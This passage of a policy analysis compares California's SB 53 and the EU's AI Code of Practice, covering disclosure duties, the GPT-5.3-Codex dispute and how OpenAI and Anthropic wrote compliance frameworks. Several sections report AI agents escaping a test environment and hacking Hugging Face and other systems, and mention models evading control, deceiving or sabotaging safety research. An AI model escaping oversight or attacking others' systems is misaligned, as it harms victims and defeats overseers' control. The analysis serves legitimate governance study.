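Privacy policies are a closer comparison where a framework covers actions a developer takes for particular users or governments, such as monitoring accounts or notifying an authority. A developer could limit those passages to one jurisdiction, as Pinterest did with its list. It may also have a legal reason to do so, since Facebook's settlement shows that a promise made to everyone can bring penalties in a country whose law never required the promise.

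## California's duty to publish a safety framework

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, legally requires large AI developers to take precautions that they mostly choose themselves. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write a framework for its most powerful models, implement it, comply with it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on its website. This goes further than California's 2003 privacy law, which mostly required websites to describe what they did with people's data.

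The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or acting without meaningful oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes, for example, a chatbot giving one user terrible medical advice.

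### The ten subjects

Five of the ten subjects a framework must cover concern finding dangers and acting on them. The developer has to explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

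The developer must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and how it identifies and handles critical safety incidents. Finally, it must explain how it draws on national and international standards, how it makes sure that its staff follow the framework, and when it updates the framework.

On each subject, the developer has to describe how it "approaches" the matter. For example, it must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. The bill was stricter in July 2025, when it would have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and state how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee also proposed yearly independent audits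 from 2030. Legislators later dropped the audits and narrowed the bill in other ways to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the committee.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken its precautions, and the version on its website may be out of date for up to 30 days.

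### A report with each new model

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It contains basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. The July bill would also have required a developer to explain why it released any model that posed a catastrophic risk, and to state how much time and access it had given outside assessors.

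Under SB 53, a developer can put the information required in a transparency report in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". This makes it easy for a company to use the same model card to comply with Californian law and to inform readers everywhere else. California's Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, allows for California-specific passages in privacy policies.

The published texts can still omit a good deal. The Act lets developers redact some material and requires them to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a state agency in confidence.

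### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption, would take about 116 days to do this. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

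| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Publish a framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

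SB 53's definitions don't mention where a developer is based or where it sells its models, so by their wording a company in Paris or Hangzhou is covered if it passes both thresholds. By contrast, the legislature's summary of the bill describes an older Californian law on training data as applying to systems "made publicly available to Californians for use". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) nevertheless describes SB 53's transparency report as due when a developer releases a model in California. A judge might read that limit into the Act, and a Californian court may have no power over a foreign developer that does no business in the state.

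The revenue threshold would exclude few of the largest foreign groups, because the Act counts the revenue of affiliates. Alibaba easily exceeds it, so whether the Act's definitions cover Alibaba depends on how much computing power it uses to train a model. In October 2025 few models anywhere had crossed the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that recent models from OpenAI and xAI had, and expected other major developers to follow soon.

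They also note that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although American government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers in California and Seoul therefore learned nothing new about DeepSeek's models from SB 53. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should change these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can tell that the Act covers a company, which is difficult when only the company knows how much computing power it used.

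### Claims of global effect

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, predicts in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that any AI rules California enforces will have "global repercussions", because the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. It expects regulators and users overseas to benefit from more public information about the most advanced models. Its summary of the Act mentions fines of up to $10 million and a power for the Attorney General to redefine large developers, but neither is in the law Newsom signed.

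The institute is right that the text spreads at once. But the argument based on company headquarters differs from Bradford's, in which a jurisdiction gains influence because foreign firms want to sell to its consumers. Singer and Phillips-Robins also emphasise where the companies are, and rank California and the American federal government as the two authorities best able to bind frontier developers. A local headquarters makes a company easier to sue, but a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still fall within the Act's definitions.

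According to the institute, Newsom has encouraged other jurisdictions to use SB 53 as a blueprint for their own laws. If they did, its rules would spread de jure. Singer and Phillips-Robins also call the Act a possible blueprint. Singer was a lead writer of the report on which the legislature based the Act's principles, so he isn't a disinterested judge of its influence.

There are similar bills in New York and Michigan. New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the bill isn't evidence that New York copied California. Some observers did think California's example might help persuade New York's governor to sign it. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

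OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). An expert told Fortune that the proposal might hold back OpenAI's competitors, which would fit Bradford's account of why companies lobby for rules they already follow. OpenAI had another reason to appear in favour of regulation, because a month earlier its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

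### Frameworks that already existed

When California's law requires a company to publish a text that people abroad can read, the company may have already published it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, many of them after that summit. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice.

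An official in Paris could therefore read several frameworks before the Act took effect. The legislature complained that some developers' reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. It responded by requiring each framework to discuss at least the ten listed subjects, but it left developers to decide how strict their precautions should be.

The more important addition may be that large developers can no longer let publication lapse. A company that published a framework voluntarily could take it down, ignore it, or release its next model without a model card. From 2026, a large developer that does any of these things risks a penalty. This benefit is hard to measure because it consists largely of keeping pages online that might otherwise have disappeared. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 frameworks would miss it wherever a company kept roughly the same text.

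### Why a company might write less

A legal duty to publish can also make the published text less informative. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to publish it. The Act doesn't set how strict the framework must be, so the developer decides how much to promise and therefore what it can later be punished for breaking.

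A company's framework could describe its approach to outside assessors by promising independent testers four weeks with every model before release, or by saying that the company consults outside experts where appropriate. If the company later finishes a model late and gives the testers two weeks, it has broken the first promise but probably not the second, so its lawyers will prefer the second.

Because the company publishes one text for everyone, readers in Paris and Seoul also get the vaguer sentence. If the document were easy to divide, the company could give Californians the cautious version and keep the detailed one for countries where it faced no penalty. Non-divisibility can therefore spread the effects of legal caution abroad, just as it would spread a stricter text.

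SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks, either. The wording isn't limited to documents the Act requires, so it could cover a blog post or an interview with a French newspaper.

The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which answers part of this worry. A company that reports a test result honestly won't break the rule merely because later research proves the result wrong, so it has less reason to leave out uncertain findings.

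But the exception covers only statements, not a developer's failure to do what its framework promised. The company that gave its testers two weeks therefore couldn't use it to defend breaking its promise. It would have been safer to change the framework first and publish its reasons. Because developers can change their promises, making a specific one is less risky for them, but the promise is also less useful to readers.

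The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity or a long investigation might worry a company more. The case for expecting vaguer frameworks rests on these incentives. To show whether companies have become more cautious, researchers would need to compare specific promises made before and after the Act, including those of developers it doesn't cover.

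### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI disputed the accusation, which concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

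For models with high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It had said in the model's system card that the additional safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model hadn't shown that ability.

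OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project considered this inadequate because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group whose sister organisation sponsored SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

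The ambiguity helped OpenAI's defence. If the framework had stated plainly that every model in the high category must have the safeguards, the company could have disputed little except whether it had installed them. Other developers could conclude that loosely worded commitments are safer, as expected from the argument about legal caution.

If the system card narrowed the circumstances in which the safeguards were necessary, OpenAI had arguably changed its framework and, under the 30-day rule, owed the public a revised version with a justification. It had nothing more to publish if the card only explained what the framework already meant. The Midas Project thought the company should have clarified any unclear rule before it released the model.

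Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the alleged breach was particularly embarrassing because SB 53 required so little. A company could choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it was honest and followed the plan. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have since announced any finding or penalty over the release.

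Only California's Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalties, so anyone else who notices a broken promise, in California or abroad, has to persuade him to sue. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and the Act doesn't specify how to count violations when a company breaks the same promise repeatedly.

### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI later that year over its conduct during testing. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta announced an investigation in September. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he then also demanded information about other cybersecurity incidents, while his office continued to monitor AI companies' compliance with Californian law.

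California's Attorney General filed the suit on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of such a case.

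Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how securely it tested and monitored its models. SB 53 deals with very similar conduct, but the older laws offer him different remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. He also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

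The suit weakens the case for blaming SB 53 if companies write less. OpenAI's public assurances about safety exposed it to legal action under laws already in force, so cautious companies had a reason even before 2026 to avoid bold promises. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking a framework, even if nobody can show that the company misled anyone.

OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported in mid-November.

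Some of the alleged harm happened abroad. Bonta's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases containing health information, and IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If the court orders OpenAI to test its models more securely, Australians may be safer.

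## The EU Code of Practice: a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice agrees to write down much more about its models than California requires, but most of this goes only to the EU's AI Office, and everyone else gets a summary at most.

### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. It covers technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the few models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

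The Act states these duties only briefly, so independent experts drafted a code that explains how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can use the code's transparency and copyright chapters to show that they comply with Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with Article 55.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance another way. But signing doesn't protect a company from enforcement. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

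In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta had not signed by the end of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The September list did not include Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they haven't agreed to the Code's reports and deadlines.

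### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission on 1 June 2027 that it has a model with systemic risk, and plans to offer it in the EU from 1 September. It needs an approved safety framework within four weeks of the notice (29 June) and at least two weeks before the launch (18 August), so it has to finish by 29 June. It then has five business days, until 6 July, to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

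Much of this framework resembles a Californian one, with levels of dangerous ability and safeguards for each. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far, and to explain that estimate, which its competitors would want to see.

The Model Report, the company's account of the model itself, is due by the launch on 1 September. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September. Meanwhile, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any major changes the model makes to the overall risks. Europeans could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full test results. The Code also doesn't require the office to approve the report before the launch.

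Samwald and colleagues list what the full report must contain. The company has to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. It must give all test results relevant to the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The report also covers the company's security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

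Signatories also have to give the AI Office their reasons for every release the chapter covers and describe the access and resources they gave outside evaluators. California's legislators dropped similar requirements for public reports from SB 53, but signatories to the Code still have to put this information in writing, in a confidential document.

The company must update the report if its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months unless, for example, a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed. Under Measure 10.1, it also keeps more detailed documents, including a full description of the model's architecture, for at least ten years after launch, and the AI Office can request them.

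A company can redact even the Model Report it sends to the AI Office if national security laws that apply to it require this. The Code doesn't limit the exception to European laws, so a company could remove a passage to comply with an American secrecy rule.

### When the public gets a summary

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove details if publishing them would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment.

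The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. It could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk without help. A critic could reply that publication nearly always helps, because outside researchers often find mistakes that a company and its regulator have missed. Signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which partly supports the critic. But "necessary" is stricter than "helpful", and a company that wants to publish little can rely on that wording.

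A company doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference can be a model that has passed the full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, or one already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code presumes for the company's own models, and must have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

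To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of the relevant abilities, although the company may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The company makes these comparisons itself. When a model qualifies, the public gets no summary and can't read the company's justification, which is in the Model Report.

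A company's newest flagship will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it will usually be more capable than every earlier model. The exemption matters more for the cheaper or faster models that companies release between flagships, which many people may use every day. These models don't have to undergo outside evaluation either.

Small gains in capability could also add up over a series of models. Once an exempt model has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, the company can use that model as the reference for the next one. The Code doesn't expressly prevent the company from repeating this with slightly more capable models, though it still has to find the risks of every one acceptable.

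### Who may read the full report

Information that signatories send to the AI Office under the chapter is covered by Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A researcher in Paris therefore has no more right to read a Model Report than one in Seoul. A web page is hard to confine to one country because people can copy it, but the law forbids the regulator to release a Model Report for them to copy.

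Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has suitable confidentiality agreements with them. A Korean authority might see part of a Model Report this way, but the Korean public wouldn't.

The contents could still become public in other ways. The company can publish the report, and the Code lets it submit the report to the AI Office as a public link. Outside evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. After release, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office may also publicise enforcement against a provider, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

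People can also request documents under the EU's freedom-of-information rules. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs that harm. A Model Report could easily fall under either exception.

| | Code: full framework and Model Report | Code: public summaries | California: framework and transparency report |
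|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone | Anyone |
| Detail | Test results, samples, reasons for release, future plans | High-level account of risks and safeguards | Approach to ten subjects, and summaries of risk assessments |
| Trigger | Offering a model with systemic risk in the EU | The same, but only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Being a large frontier developer; releasing a new or substantially modified model |
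| Permanence | Regular updates; supporting documents available for ten years | Updates, but no minimum time online | Framework stays online, with material changes posted within 30 days |

### A Californian document for European readers

Suppose a large developer has assessed its flagship, Model A, and sent the AI Office a report on it. It then trains the model further to produce Model B, which is better at office work but scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities. If Model B meets the other conditions, the Code doesn't require a public summary. But in California, Model B counts as a substantially modified version of a frontier model, so the developer has to publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Somebody in Paris who wants to know how the developer tested Model B will read the report published for California.

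That document may not cover everything she wants to know. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive large populations into changing their beliefs. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, and it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The Code also covers models that help human hackers. If the developer publishes only what California requires, its assessment of manipulation will be in the Model Report in Brussels but not on its website.

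The AI Office can compare the web page with the Model Report. If the web page makes Model B sound safer, the office can question the company or open an investigation, but Article 78 limits what it can tell the public about the difference. California's Attorney General can sue over a misleading web page, but he doesn't automatically receive the Model Report.

Californians could also learn more from a document published under the European Code than from what their own state's law requires. California requires a developer with revenue of $300 million to publish only basic facts about a frontier model. If the developer signs the Code and offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, it may have to publish a summary of its risk assessment.

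### The Commission's questions since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on what companies were willing to show it. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them in the EU, and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or three per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose such a fine for an incomplete or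 misleading answer as well as for a breach of the safety duties.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, while others concerned copyright and unpublished summaries of training data.

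Lawyers describe the force of these requests differently. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns that they weren't as simple as that suggests. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says companies can be fined for ignoring them.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach of the rules nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

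The companies answered the August requests, and on 6 November the Commission sent both of them further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It has published neither the companies' answers nor any decision based on them.

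It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing and development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. If the four members are right, the Commission may have to rely on companies' goodwill, or on their commitments under the Code, to learn about some of the most worrying incidents.

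### Whether confidential reporting works

Companies can tell a regulator things that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may produce answers that do help, and five random samples from the test could include one of those answers. The AI Office needs such samples to check the company's conclusions, but nobody should publish them. The same is true of details of security measures. Plans for the next six months are valuable mainly to competitors. A company that had to publish all of this would probably write much less of it down.

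Companies also have less reason to be vague in a confidential report than in a published promise. A precise statement in a Model Report exposes the company only to the AI Office, although a false one can still lead to a fine. Signatories agree that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which makes early reporting less risky for them.

Some evidence suggests that companies confide in the Commission. Officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This shows that the companies were willing to share bad news early, but not that they shared more than they later published. In October the Commission claimed that its rules had forced companies to hand over information, but Regnier declined to give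 details, so outsiders could not check the claim.

The main objection to confidential reporting is that outsiders can't check whether a company follows its own safety framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on public documents and statements. If OpenAI had given its framework and test results only to a regulator, the group would have had nothing to compare. Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator has read a report carefully or ignored a warning in it.

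The AI Office may not have enough people to do the checking alone. It had 140 staff in June, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission announced 38 more staff at the end of July, but The New Indian Express put the total at only about 125 in October. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this far too few.

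A regulator also depends on what companies know. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, but the victim or a journalist may notice it.

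Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament raised a related problem in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including test results and how much computing power companies use. Publishing more wouldn't be enough, because readers can't rerun a test without access to the model. The Commission can now demand that access, but another government may delay it. The New Indian Express reported that the EU waited months to test Mythos after American export-control orders, and an EU official said this could happen again.

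## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote for several laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a public document to meet their legal duties and kept their older safety policies as voluntary commitments. Google has instead kept revising its single existing framework. The wording of these texts often shows which law a passage comes from.

### A single framework for California and the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow. It is also the public summary, under the EU Code, of a fuller framework that goes to the AI Office. OpenAI merged concepts from both sets of rules, using "systemic" risks to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones.

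OpenAI's general definition mostly follows California's SB 53. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would reach SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI gives that figure only as an example of severe harm, so its definition may still cover such an attack.

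The descriptions of particular risks are closer to the EU Code, and in one case OpenAI combined wording from the Code and SB 53 in a single sentence. The sentence defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the Code's phrase. It then adds two cases from SB 53, a model that evades its developer's or user's controls and a model that acts on its own in ways that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did them.

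| Passage in OpenAI's framework | Law it follows |
|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | California |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting on its own | California |
| Reasons for material changes, published within 30 days | California |
| Harmful manipulation as a category of risk | EU |
| Four headings on security, in the order of the Code's security appendix | EU |
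| A decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report | EU |

Readers in California therefore get some content that only the EU required. The best example is manipulation. The Code called for OpenAI to cover it, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, suggests that the company wouldn't have covered manipulation by choice. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports critics' complaint that OpenAI had quietly dropped it from that policy. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company added five "research categories" when it revised the policy, but manipulation isn't one of them. An earlier version of the policy had covered manipulation, so the Code seems to have brought the subject back.

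A reader in Los Angeles learns little about manipulation from OpenAI's new framework, except that the company regards influence operations and election interference as systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other three categories, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It describes no tiers of ability for manipulation, although it warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially. It describes three for cyberattacks, and at the highest a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

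OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. That is plausible, because a laboratory test can't easily reproduce a propaganda campaign that many accounts carry out over weeks or months. But under this approach, OpenAI doesn't state what level of manipulative ability would lead it to hold back a model.

The passage would also be hard to enforce in California, since it promises so little. The Attorney General might argue that OpenAI must follow the whole document because the company calls all of it its SB 53 framework. OpenAI could answer that a Californian framework concerns only catastrophic risks as the state defines them.

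Both laws also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI puts them in the same category as chemical and biological weapons, but the category's two higher tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A company may therefore have to add a heading to match a legal definition, even if it has nothing to test under it.

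### Clauses for Europe alone

Parts of OpenAI's framework apply only in the EU. The company will update a model's Model Report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, but only for models covered by the AI Act. Its promise of a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework also applies only "for the EU Code of Practice". OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, is responsible for the Code.

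These clauses resemble Pinterest's list of privacy rights for Europeans, but reassessing a model, unlike deleting one person's data, can produce findings that matter outside Europe. If OpenAI reassesses a model because of the Code and finds it more dangerous than expected, the finding applies in both California and Germany, provided both have the same model. Nothing in the framework stops OpenAI from limiting a new safeguard to Europe, however.

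OpenAI writes that it records its results in a Model Report, and that California's SB 53 calls such reports "Transparency Reports". This obscures how much the public will see, because only the Californian report is public. OpenAI adds that it publishes details in system cards, but doesn't say how much of the Model Report's detail they include.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the document would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which it didn't name. Its announcement lists the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. Manipulation isn't on the list, although Anthropic agreed to assess it by signing the Code. Because the Code doesn't always require a public summary, Anthropic may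 be able to share that assessment only with the AI Office. If so, Californians can read OpenAI's tentative paragraph on manipulation because of OpenAI's choice of which document would serve the EU.

Anthropic's older document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. It remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic believes good practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The two documents use "catastrophic risk" to mean different things. In a footnote to version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic defines the term as harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions such as SB 53's to separate compliance documents. The policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. An attack that killed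 60 people would fall far short of that threshold but would meet California's definition of a catastrophe.

Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, calls it the most significant update so far. Anthropic had implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level, although a footnote allowed it to relax its precautions if competitors weren't taking similar ones. It has now dropped the pause commitment, arguing that a careful company that stops alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose the ability to do safety research.

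The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against theft by hostile states is now among the recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer a company to be honest about its constraints. They also note that the new reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

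In a change that received less attention, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category there. It gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses.

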